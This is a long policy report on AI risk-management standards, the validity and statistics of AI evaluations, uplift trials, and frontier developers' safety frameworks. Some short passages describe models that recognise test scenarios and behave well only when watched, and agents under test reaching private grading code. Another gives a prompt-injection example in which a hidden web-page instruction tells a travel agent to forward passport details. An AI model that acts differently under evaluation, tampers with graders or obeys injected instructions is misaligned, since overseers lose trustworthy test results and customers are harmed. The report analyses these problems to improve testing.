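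An annex lists 38 controls in nine areas, including data quality, assessments of the system's impact, event logs, information for users and relations with suppliers. The company checks its planned controls against the list for omissions and can add controls from elsewhere. It then writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or excluded each control.

A company that buys a finished model can reasonably exclude controls on preparing training data, since it has little use for them. It has a weaker case for excluding the control that lets outsiders report harm if its reason is that it already has a complaints line. An auditor can ask for evidence and reject a poor reason, but the standard sets no minimum number of controls.

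### Two companies with very different results

Suppose companies A and B both run medical advice services and follow all three documents carefully. Both write policies, consult patients, assess their risks and justify the controls they exclude. Company A decides in advance that its service may miss at most 1% of emergencies. Company B sets the limit at 10%, arguing that its users would otherwise rely on a web search.

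Each company then tests its service on the same 1,000 written descriptions of emergencies. Company A's service misses 6 and company B's misses 84, so both are within their limits. If 10,000 people with real emergencies consult each service in a year, and the services miss emergencies at the same rates as in the test, company A's service will miss about 60 of them and company B's about 840. Both companies could still claim to follow the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 23894, and both could pass an audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

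Company B might still run into trouble. NIST asks for a "reasonable" tolerance where no established rule exists, and an auditor might find the comparison with a web search unconvincing. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires company B to assess the consequences for individuals, which makes 840 missed emergencies difficult to ignore. A regulator or a court could also step in. But all three documents are process standards, because none sets a numerical limit that company B's service would fail. A performance standard would set a maximum share of missed emergencies on an agreed test, and company B would have to improve its service or stop claiming to meet the standard.

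The process has some value even for company B. Its managers had to choose a limit, run a test and record the outcome, so they can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know the result. A court that obtained the records could compare them with company A's. Patients probably couldn't compare the two services this way, because none of the three documents requires either company to publish its figure.

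### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

NIST deliberately left risk tolerance out of the AI RMF because it depends so much on the use and the organisation. That is reasonable for a framework meant to cover both film recommendations and medical advice. But NIST acknowledged in its 2024 plan for AI standards that organisations also lack an established way to set and apply a risk tolerance, so Company B had no known method to follow when it chose 10%.

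Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and individual companies can't choose their own. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

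IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk-assessment methods, describes several general techniques for setting a tolerance. One, "risk bearing capacity", is the amount of risk an organisation can take on without endangering its stability or long-term goals. It would be a bad guide for a medical advice service. A company with large cash reserves and good insurance can withstand more lawsuits than a small one, but a missed heart attack is just as dangerous for its users.

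A better candidate is the rule that a company should reduce safety risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, company B would find it hard to defend a miss rate of 8.4% if company A had achieved 0.6% with a similar model at a similar cost. Somebody still has to judge what is practicable, and the rule loses much of its benefit if company B makes that judgment alone.

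### Standards that start from harm to people

Product safety has a different tradition, set out in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to deal with safety when they write standards. The guide defines risk by how likely harm is and how severe it would be, so a late launch doesn't count. Under the guide, designers should first remove the danger from the product itself, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions last. The reasoning is that a safe design tends to stay safe, while guards can fail and people ignore warnings.

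ISO 14971 applies this approach to medical devices. The manufacturer identifies hazards, traces how each one could injure a patient, estimates the risk and works through the safety measures in the preferred order. It then judges the remaining risk and keeps collecting information after the device goes on sale.

For the medical advice service, this analysis would start with a failure to recognise a patient's heart attack and work back through everything that could cause that failure. The company might decide that any mention of chest pain should trigger a fixed instruction to call an ambulance instead of an answer from the model. It would consider a notice telling users to consult a doctor only after measures like this. Under the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001, the company could rely mainly on that notice if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

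The contrast has limits, because ISO 14971 is a process standard too. It requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't supply them. Its advantages are that it focuses on harm, ranks safety measures and is used in a field where regulators examine many products before sale. Whether medical-device law covers an advice service depends on the country and what the company claims the service does.

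This suggests that process standards work best when somebody outside the company checks the result. Medical devices often get such a check but general-purpose models mostly don't, so the same process rules probably protect the models' users less than they protect patients.

### Open problems at each stage

Ziosi and colleagues went through risk management stage by stage and listed 39 unsolved problems for frontier AI. They sorted these into three classes. In the first, researchers don't agree on the science. In the second, AI or the way companies handle it conflicts with established risk management. In the third, people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. The problems are distributed as follows.

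| Stage | No scientific consensus | Conflict with established frameworks | Poor implementation | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 (one of unclear class) |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 8 | 18 | 12 | 39 |

At the planning stage, companies are supposed to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. A medical advice service designed for adults will get questions from parents about babies, and an answer that looks safe could be dangerous for a baby. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't list such misuses systematically, and they class this as poor implementation. A standard could address part of the problem simply by requiring the list.

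Risk identification includes recording the safeguards already in place and how well they work. Engineers in older industries know from long experience which safeguards fail and why, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old, and some have no sustained record in real use. The medical advice company may have a filter that blocks questions about drug doses, but it can't be confident that the filter will still work after the supplier updates the model. The review finds a lack of scientific consensus in this area.

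Risk analysis is meant to estimate how likely and how severe a harm is. AI companies rely heavily on tests of what a model can do, but even good tests of this kind don't measure harm directly. Suppose half the people whom company B's service wrongly reassures stay at home, and the delay kills one in ten of those who do. With the tested miss rate of 8.4%, that comes to 42 deaths per 10,000 emergencies. If only one in 20 stays at home, because most people with severe symptoms call an ambulance whatever a website tells them, the same test result corresponds to about four deaths.

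To estimate the missing steps, a company would have to combine test results with data on how people use the service, incident reports and expert judgment. Researchers have started to do this for cyberattacks. In one approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, analysts choose typical attacks, divide each into steps and estimate what attackers could do without AI. They then use test scores to estimate roughly how much AI changes each step, and combine the estimates into an overall figure. Researchers have built nine risk models this way so far, but there is no settled way to combine such different kinds of evidence. The review classes this gap as a conflict with established risk management, which calls for an estimate of harm at this point.

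At the evaluation stage, the company decides whether the total risk is acceptable. The medical advice service might miss emergencies, send healthy people to hospital and leak health records. Making it more cautious would reduce the first harm and increase the second. Traditional methods can add up weighted risks, or accept an increase in one risk if other risks fall by at least as much. It isn't clear that either method works when the harms are as different as a death and a loss of privacy. There is also no agreement on whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to stop a launch. AI developers' safety frameworks mostly judge risks one at a time, without explicitly evaluating the total.

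Guide 51's order of preference for mitigations, which starts with safe design, may not suit general-purpose models, because the measure that acts earliest isn't always the most reliable. For these models, the closest thing to safe design is probably filtering the training data so that the model never learns something dangerous. According to Ziosi and colleagues, early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model ignorant of complex scientific subjects but doesn't reliably remove simpler tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous ability, but determined users can often bring it back. The medical advice company is in a weaker position still, because it can redesign its own service but can't control how the supplier trained the model.

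These counts are only a rough guide. The review covers a selection of problems, leaves out monitoring and communication, and doesn't rank problems by seriousness. It lists few problems for evaluation, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list may simply mean researchers understand that stage poorly. The review proposes no solutions, but it names the groups best placed to find them, which include standards bodies for 12 of the 39 problems and AI developers for nearly all.

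### Are flexible rules good enough for now?

Supporters of process standards can accept most of this and still argue that no better option exists yet. They can cite NIST's view that process frameworks matter most while AI lacks the measurements that performance standards need. Without an agreed way to measure a risk, a committee can't define what counts as an effective safeguard against it.

Setting a pass mark too early could also do harm. If a committee chose 1,000 medical cases today and set a limit on missed emergencies, developers might tune their services to those cases and do no better on others. NIST warns that people can oversimplify or game measurements and come to rely on them in unexpected ways. A rule that requires a company to reassess its service after a major change still applies when the company switches to a new model. The records from those reassessments could help a committee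 write a better performance standard later.

The argument assumes that following the process leads companies to find and reduce real risks. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which compares AI practice with disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They warn that people often come to treat risk management as an end in itself, separate from any reduction in risk.

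One example is a machine-learning model that helped decide which American patients should get extra care. It used past spending to measure how ill patients were. Because the US health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same conditions, the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias and still missed the problem. Even if they had documented their chosen measure and tested the model against it, the results could have looked excellent. A careful user of the AI RMF might have caught the mistake, since one subcategory covers checking that a measure captures what it is supposed to, but companies are free to skip that subcategory.

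Boeing's 737 MAX is a different kind of failure. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked in a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots weren't told about, and fatal crashes followed. The medical advice company would make a similar mistake if it relied on the model supplier's test results and never tested its own service. The AI RMF calls for tests in conditions like those of actual use. That rule is sound, but companies may not follow it.

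These problems are not a good reason to replace process rules with simple pass marks. Kroll and colleagues are at least as critical of benchmark scores, because accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Most of their suggestions are about how organisations behave, such as giving senior staff responsibility for safety, rewarding employees who look for faults, and making decisions that outsiders can trace. A process standard can require all of these, but completing the paperwork is weak evidence of safety, even when a company does it sincerely.

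Unsettled science also explains less of the current flexibility in standards than defenders of that flexibility suggest. Only eight of the 39 problems in the review by Ziosi and colleagues are mainly about a lack of scientific consensus. The categories overlap, and some of the 18 conflicts with established frameworks also involve unsettled science. But the review attributes 12 problems to poor implementation, and the need for more research is a weak reason to delay fixing those.

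A stricter process standard could therefore require companies to list foreseeable misuses, state their risk tolerance in terms of harm to people, and publish that tolerance alongside their test results. None of this would require new measurements. Company B would have to tell the public that it accepts missing one emergency in ten, which might persuade it to choose a lower limit.

Companies could fairly object that publication might leave everyone knowing less, because lawyers might advise them to keep their tolerances vague or to avoid tests that could embarrass them. Giving the figures in confidence to a regulator or an independent assessor would reduce that problem, but it wouldn't help patients choose between services.

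The defence also supports process rules only "for now", but none of the three documents contains a plan for replacing them. Without a date or a test for doing so, temporary rules can easily become permanent. In 2023, NIST promised to work with others on ways to evaluate whether the AI RMF makes AI systems more trustworthy. Three years later, Lane's report for NIST still found no shared method for judging whether AI standards achieve their goals.

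Standards committees could start with narrow uses, such as medical triage, where harm is easier to define. Doctors can usually establish afterwards whether a patient had an emergency, and researchers can compare a triage service's advice with that of experienced nurses, though they would still need to check the results against what happens to real patients. A committee could probably agree on a limit for missed emergencies long before anyone could set one for the total risk of the underlying general-purpose model.

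## Whether AI systems can be measured well enough for test standards

A limit on missed emergencies needs a test people can trust. The two medical advice companies' scores are useful only if another laboratory would get similar results and the services would do about as well with real patients. There is little evidence on either point for most current AI tests.

### What a test standard needs

To test a bicycle helmet, a laboratory drops it from a set height onto a steel anvil and measures how sharply the dummy head inside slows down. A test standard of this kind needs five things:

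- A defined quantity: the peak deceleration of the dummy head has a unit and a single meaning.
- A repeatable procedure: the standard fixes the height, the anvil and the temperature of the helmet.
- A stated uncertainty: the laboratory knows how far its reading may be from the true value.
- Agreement between laboratories: two of them get similar results for the same model of helmet.
- A known link to real use: helmets that do well in the drop also protect heads in crashes.

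Researchers who study tests distinguish three kinds of validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure, such as reasoning or fairness. It has internal validity if the result comes from the system being tested and not from a fault in the set-up. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test. For example, a medical exam could be a good test of a chatbot's knowledge but a poor guide to how it advises a frightened parent.

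Government evaluators have begun to work with these ideas. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators agreed by bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It says evaluators should define the ability they want to measure, justify their choice of benchmark and check automatic grades against human ones. But the guide covers only automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out red-teaming, AI agents, a model's tendency to behave in certain ways, and studies of how much a model helps people. These areas include many of the tests that matter most for safety.

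### What the scores stand for

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of benchmark validity. Twenty-nine experts read 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are disputed, such as that of "harmlessness". Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended concept, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

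More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, which can skew a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate, because reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences. Still, the 16% figure would remain low after correcting for any plausible reviewer error.

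A paper can defend its benchmark well and still be wrong about what it measures, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) analyzed benchmark scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They reasoned that two benchmarks for the same concept should rank the models in a similar order, and that benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. After dropping eight benchmarks that either couldn't separate the models or ranked them unreliably, they compared the other 48.

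When two safety benchmarks were both meant to measure bias, refusal of harmful requests or detection of unsafe content, the correlation between their rankings of models was often close to zero or negative, so a model could look safe on one and unsafe on the other. On several other safety subjects, such as ethics and privacy, rankings correlated more strongly with models' general ability, positively or negatively, than with each other.

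Sharing an answer format and scoring method also predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in the same statistical model. When Desai and colleagues simply separated the benchmarks graded by an AI model from the rest, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, shows how a test score can mislead. A typical question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might a model that reads carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, and a developer could raise it by improving a model's reading comprehension. It is often the only bias result that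 developers report for new commercial models.

Desai and colleagues point out that bias may be several different things that have no reason to correlate, so weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Either way, a standards committee can't write a test for "bias" until it has decided which bias, against whom and in what task.

In the same study, however, benchmarks for over-refusal, a model's habit of turning down harmless requests, behaved as their designers intended. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on the over-refusal benchmarks, and the two groups of benchmarks clearly measured different things. The designers had started from a narrow problem that existing tests missed, and the first useful test standards will probably address narrow problems too.

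### How far to trust a number

Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly, a score of 90%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger pool, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 200) = 0.042,

or about 4 points either way. The model's true rate across the pool could easily be 86% or 94%. A second model scores 93%. The margin on the difference between two such scores is about 5.5 points, so a gap of 3 points could be luck. To get the margin on a single score down to 1 point, the evaluators would need nearly 3,500 questions.

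Evaluators can do better if both models answer the same 200 questions. If the second model got right everything the first did, plus six more, chance alone would produce a result this lopsided only about once in 32 tries. If it gained ten questions and lost four, the net gain would still be six, but the evidence would be much weaker. Evaluators who publish only the two percentages leave this information out.

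NIST's February 2026 report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Estimates of generalised accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A hospital choosing between them wants to know how they will perform on future patients, so it should normally ask for generalised accuracy and its wider margin of error.

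For that report, NIST analysed 22 models on three common benchmarks with a method that estimates the difficulty of each question along with each model's ability. The method gave similar scores with narrower margins of error, but it required more assumptions. It also showed differences that average scores hide. For example, a group of models scored roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but each model tended to get the same table question right or wrong every time and was less consistent on the arguments. A company can warn its customers about a kind of question its product always gets wrong, but it can't do much about errors that happen only some of the time.

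Safety tests often look for rare failures, which are harder to measure. A system with a true failure rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 independent trials (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If people used that system two million times a day, it would fail about 6,000 times a day. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure.

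The trials also have to be independent, which they often aren't. If a laboratory wrote 50 scenarios and ran each one 20 times, and the system always behaved the same way in a given scenario, the 1,000 runs would count as only 50 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6%.

Neither of the two medical advice companies has quite shown that it meets its own limit. Company A's limit was 1%, but its 6 misses in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3%. Company B's limit was 10%, but its 84 misses are compatible with a true rate slightly above 10%. A performance standard would have to specify whether the limit applies to the measured score or to the top of its margin of error, because a company with a small test could pass by luck if only the measured score counted.

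### The same test in different hands

Statistical margins assume that everyone runs the test in the same way. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, a large benchmark study from Stanford, on the three models and 14 benchmarks that both had covered. The correlation between the rankings averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, where the model had to write an answer that exactly matched the expected text. The gap is probably because the HELM team had first shown the models a few worked examples. These figures are rough, since with only three models, swapping two neighbours in a ranking lowers the correlation on a benchmark from 1 to 0.5. Desai and colleagues could drop the four benchmarks from their analysis, but a regulator couldn't drop a benchmark after a company had failed it.

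A standard could fix the prompts as well as the grading, though the good case is for fixing the grading. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators always score answers in the same way but vary how they obtain them according to their purpose. A fixed prompt that suits one model may make another look less capable than it is, which is unfair when a customer is comparing products. The same error is dangerous when a government wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack, because attackers will keep trying until they find a prompt that works. In that case evaluators try to get the best performance they can, so the result depends partly on their own skill.

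Tests of AI agents have more parts that can go wrong. The best evidence comes from UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, in which national AI institutes studied together how such tests fail. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, they gave two models about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two other models graded the results, and people checked the grades. The grading models disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

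An error of that kind can make test results seriously misleading. Suppose people judge 400 of 1,000 agent runs to be safe and the grading model disagrees with them on 230. If all its errors are lenient, it reports a pass rate of 63% instead of 40%. If half are lenient and half are strict, the pass rate is correct but 230 of the individual verdicts are wrong. Running more tests would fix neither problem. UK AISI concludes that such graders can't yet reliably replace people in judging how agents behave.

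The part on cybersecurity is a good example of weak internal validity. On 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into bugs in their virtual machines. The tasks were still solvable, but some failures probably reflected the laboratory's software more than the model. One model's accuracy fell as the evaluators raised the setting that controls randomness, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, made almost no difference, though UK AISI warns that this may not hold for more capable models.

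The institutes wanted to learn about methods, and after a common baseline each of them varied different settings. In an ordinary comparison between laboratories, by contrast, everyone tests an identical sample blind. AI makes such comparisons easier because copies of a model are identical, but harder because many of the most capable models run on their developers' computers and can change between one laboratory's test and the next. A test standard would at least have to require a frozen version of the model.

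### From the test to real use

A model can score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems that they consider a generally valid test. Models have done significantly worse on new questions of the same type, so some were probably trained on the originals or close copies. This can happen without cheating, because public questions spread across the internet. Years of effort to raise one score also favour techniques that happen to suit that benchmark.

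Secret questions are the obvious remedy for contamination. In July 2026 NIST (2026) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform on which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data that outsiders can't see. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. According to NIST's road map (2026), the platform started with results from one model but should eventually cover hundreds of tasks, and the published scores will include measures of uncertainty. The design is sound, but outsiders can't inspect secret questions for mistakes. Publishing retired questions after each round would help.

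Secrecy does less to address models that recognise when they are being tested. Unlike a helmet, a language model may notice signs of a test, such as that the bank it is working for has no other customers. Suppose a model behaves harmfully in 2% of real conversations, but recognises 90% of test scenarios and behaves well in those. In 1,000 tests, evaluators would see about two failures instead of 20. Based on the joint exercise, its participants recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly to make models less likely to realise they are in a simulation. But no scenario can be perfectly realistic, and each will cost more to build as models get better at spotting small inconsistencies.

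Evaluators also have to protect the test, because in July 2026 agents being tested gained access to private grading code. NIST's list of recent publications now includes key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

The most direct check on external validity is to compare a system's test results with what happens after release. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and shared terms for this monitoring as still at an early stage. NIST also notes, in its list of open questions on measurement, that many evaluations have no relevant baseline, such as the performance of people doing the same job. Without one, a hospital can't tell whether an AI triage service that misses 2% of emergencies is better or worse than its nurses.

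### What committees and NIST are drafting

SC 42's main project on testing is the ISO/IEC 42119 series. Part 2, an overview from 2025, applies established software-testing practice to AI. Later parts cover verification and validation, and include newly registered projects on red-teaming and the quality of text-generating systems. An overview helps a company plan its tests, but two laboratories could follow it and still run quite different tests.

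Robustness standards are more exact but address a narrower problem. ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers the use of formal methods to prove mathematically how a neural network behaves across a whole range of inputs. A proof might show that a network still recognises a stop sign after any change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials, but it does not cover snow or a sticker on the sign. The method is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because nobody has a good definition of a 1% change in the meaning of a sentence. European lawmakers included "robustness" in the AI Act without specifying which kind.

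NIST's documents are guidelines, and most give general advice on how to evaluate well. The January 2026 draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices were established and which were only emerging. It makes sense to settle that question before a committee turns any of them into requirements.

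NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) sets out a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment, made up of several tests that each produce data on something it cares about. The framework's strength is that a bank and a hospital could both use it, but if every organisation designs its own assessment, nobody can compare the results. NIST has also piloted an index that combines several kinds of evidence about how an AI system performs in context. In the pilot's report, NIST says it is still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final figure.

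### Measuring how much AI helps people do harm

A test score on dangerous chemistry doesn't show whether a model would help anyone make a weapon. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), a benchmark called DualChem is meant to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. But a model may answer exam questions that a novice would never think to ask, or give correct instructions that a novice can't carry out. Governments want to know how much further a person gets with the model than without it, which is known as uplift.

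NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guideline on this, SP 2400-801, in November. The strongest established method is a randomised trial like those in medicine:

1. Researchers choose a threat and a type of person, such as a biology graduate with no laboratory experience, and find a harmless task that needs similar skills.
2. They choose a baseline, usually whatever that person could do with an internet search.
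3. They recruit suitable people and assign them at random to work with the AI system or without it.
4. Both groups get the same time, materials and incentive to succeed. The first group also gets some practice with the system, so that the trial doesn't mainly measure unfamiliarity.
5. Graders score the results without knowing who had the system.
6. The researchers subtract one group's success rate from the other's and calculate a margin of error.
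7. Experts judge what a gain on the harmless task implies for the real threat.

Random assignment makes the comparison trustworthy because it is unlikely to put all the more skilled people in one group. The weak points are the sample size and the last step. Suppose 20 of 100 people succeed without the system and 30 of 100 with it. The difference is 10 points with a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from a slight drop in the success rate to a doubling of it. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, the researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group. If each person spends a week in a laboratory, few organisations can pay for the study.

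A small trial that finds no significant uplift is therefore weak evidence of safety, although a developer may be tempted to present it as reassuring. The results also become outdated quickly, because by the time a trial ends, the developer may have released a better model and the search engine used by the comparison group may have added an AI assistant. Researchers also cannot ethically let people attempt the real task, which is the only check that would settle the last step.

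Even so, a standard for how to run and report such trials seems achievable. It could require researchers to publish the planned sample size and the baseline before they start, and to report the largest uplift their data can't rule out. Neither requirement depends on agreement about how much uplift is too much, which for now the companies mostly decide.

### Attacks have names before defences have tests

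Security standards usually begin with vocabulary. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a November draft that classifies attacks on AI systems by the type of learning, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft focuses on AI agents and describes ways to reduce the damage from attacks. NIST wants it to provide a common language for later standards and practice guides on assessing security. A shared list of attacks is useful because it lets different laboratories at least agree on which attacks they tried.

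Knowing the name of a defence doesn't mean knowing how well it works. Suppose an agent that books travel reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to forward the customer's passport details. A laboratory tries 500 known versions of this trick, and the defence blocks them all. The earlier calculation would put the failure rate below 0.6%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same collection. Real attackers study the defence and search for a version that gets through, which they can then use on every customer. A fair test needs skilled people or programs that adapt their attacks to the defence, so its result depends on how good they are and how long they try. This is the main reason red-teaming is so hard to standardise, even though NIST put it in its top tier of urgent topics.

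In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that seems to add to the difficulty. The proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that for any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those rules. NIST presents the proof as support for a security model in which defenders keep monitoring and updating an AI system after release.

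The proof is a good argument against any certificate that promises complete and permanent security. It is less useful for deciding how much testing is worthwhile, because a limit in principle doesn't establish how often failures will happen or how bad they will be. A bank, for example, needs to know whether to expect one break-in a year or one a century. Security measures can still be worthwhile if they don't prevent every failure, as door locks are.

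Even without the proof, a one-time test would be insufficient, because the supplier updates the model, the customer connects it to new tools and attackers publish new attacks. A test before release can still usefully screen out systems that fall to well-known attacks. Its certificate should name the version, list the attacks that the laboratory tried and lapse when the system or the known attacks change substantially. Continuous monitoring can then look for what the test missed, but it also needs measurements, and according to Rao and colleagues, monitoring methods are no more mature than the tests they would supplement.

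### Which tests are closest to a standard

The table ranks topics from most to least mature on the five requirements. The order is a judgment, and the middle of the table is the most open to dispute.

| Topic | What is in place | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on narrow tasks with checkable answers | Clear quantity, known statistics, secret test data | Evidence for each particular use |
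| Robustness to small, defined changes in input | Exact definitions and some mathematical proofs | A link to the changes that happen in practice |
| General knowledge and reasoning | Repeatable automated tests | Distinct concepts; protection from contamination |
| Over-refusal and refusal | Evidence that they are separate behaviours | Agreement among refusal benchmarks |
| Uplift | A sound method with a fairly direct link to harm | Affordable samples; results that last |
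| Bias in language models | Many benchmarks | Agreement on what they measure |
| Safety of AI agents | Shared test environments and early joint exercises | Reliable grading; agreement between laboratories |
| Resistance to determined attackers | A common vocabulary | A way to allow for attackers who adapt |
| Rare harmful behaviour in models that recognise tests | Advice on realistic scenarios | Almost everything else |

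Accuracy on narrow tasks ranks first because doctors or engineers can say what the right answer is, and a laboratory can count errors. Standards already exist for this kind of measurement, such as the one for systems that sort items into categories. Uplift is harder to rank. Its method is better than any lower in the table, and its results bear more directly on harm than any higher up, but the tests are difficult to make routine because they are very expensive and go out of date within months. Bias ranks below uplift because more benchmarks won't help until their designers agree on what they are measuring.

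The topics at the bottom matter most for frontier models. They are at the bottom partly because the features that make those models worrying, such as acting independently and adapting to circumstances, also spoil tests that depend on a fixed procedure.

Measurement has improved in some respects since the period that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Evaluators have better statistical tools and more access to secret data, and some now report their uncertainty even when it is inconvenient. In its assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, NIST gave a wider margin of uncertainty for the model's cyber ability than for other models', because the estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Reporting that margin is much more useful than giving a false ranking, though it may frustrate officials who want a simple one.

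Based on these habits, a committee could now require anyone who publishes a safety score to state the number of independent test cases, the exact version and settings, the margin of error, and how often the grader agreed with people. Laboratories can record all of this without solving any of the problems in the table's last column. The requirement wouldn't itself improve a weak test, but buyers could see that the test was weak, and developers whose tests had 50 scenarios would have some reason to write more.

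## Safety rules for frontier models written outside standards bodies

Developers of frontier models decide which test results should delay a release, mostly under their own rules. The ISO/IEC standards on AI risk mainly address narrower systems, and Ziosi and colleagues list several groups trying to fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publish technical guidance that they can update easily. The EU, NIST and China's internet regulator have also issued texts, as have independent groups such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory with Concordia AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that without coordination these efforts may duplicate one another and leave companies unsure which rules apply where.

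### How a company safety framework works

A company safety framework is a published policy on what a developer will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write one, and some US states now require large developers to publish theirs. Most frameworks have the same four steps:

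1. The company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, the level of that capability at which serious harm becomes much more likely.
3. It tests new models to find out whether they have reached the threshold.
4. If a model has reached it, or the company can't rule that out, the company adds safeguards before release. These might be filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the model.

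Setting thresholds in advance is attractive because the company commits itself before it knows the result, when it has no finished model to make money from. It also doesn't have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack. But companies describe their thresholds in ordinary words, and no single test can show that a model has crossed one.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it couldn't tell whether the help the model gave in a small trial was "significant". People who drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. OpenAI made a similar choice that July for ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, although it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Nobody outside the two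 companies could have required them to take these precautions.

### Two frameworks on biological weapons

The versions that OpenAI and Anthropic published in spring 2025 show how much two frameworks can differ on the same risk.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical |
| Lower threshold | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known threats |
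| Higher threshold | Substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Testing | A full assessment when a model is notably more capable than the last one assessed | Automated tests of each new frontier model, with deeper expert testing where needed |
| Result of crossing the lower threshold | A set standard of safeguards for release, and security against most criminal groups | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and stronger security |
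| Result of crossing the higher threshold | Stricter safeguards, not yet specified | No further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |

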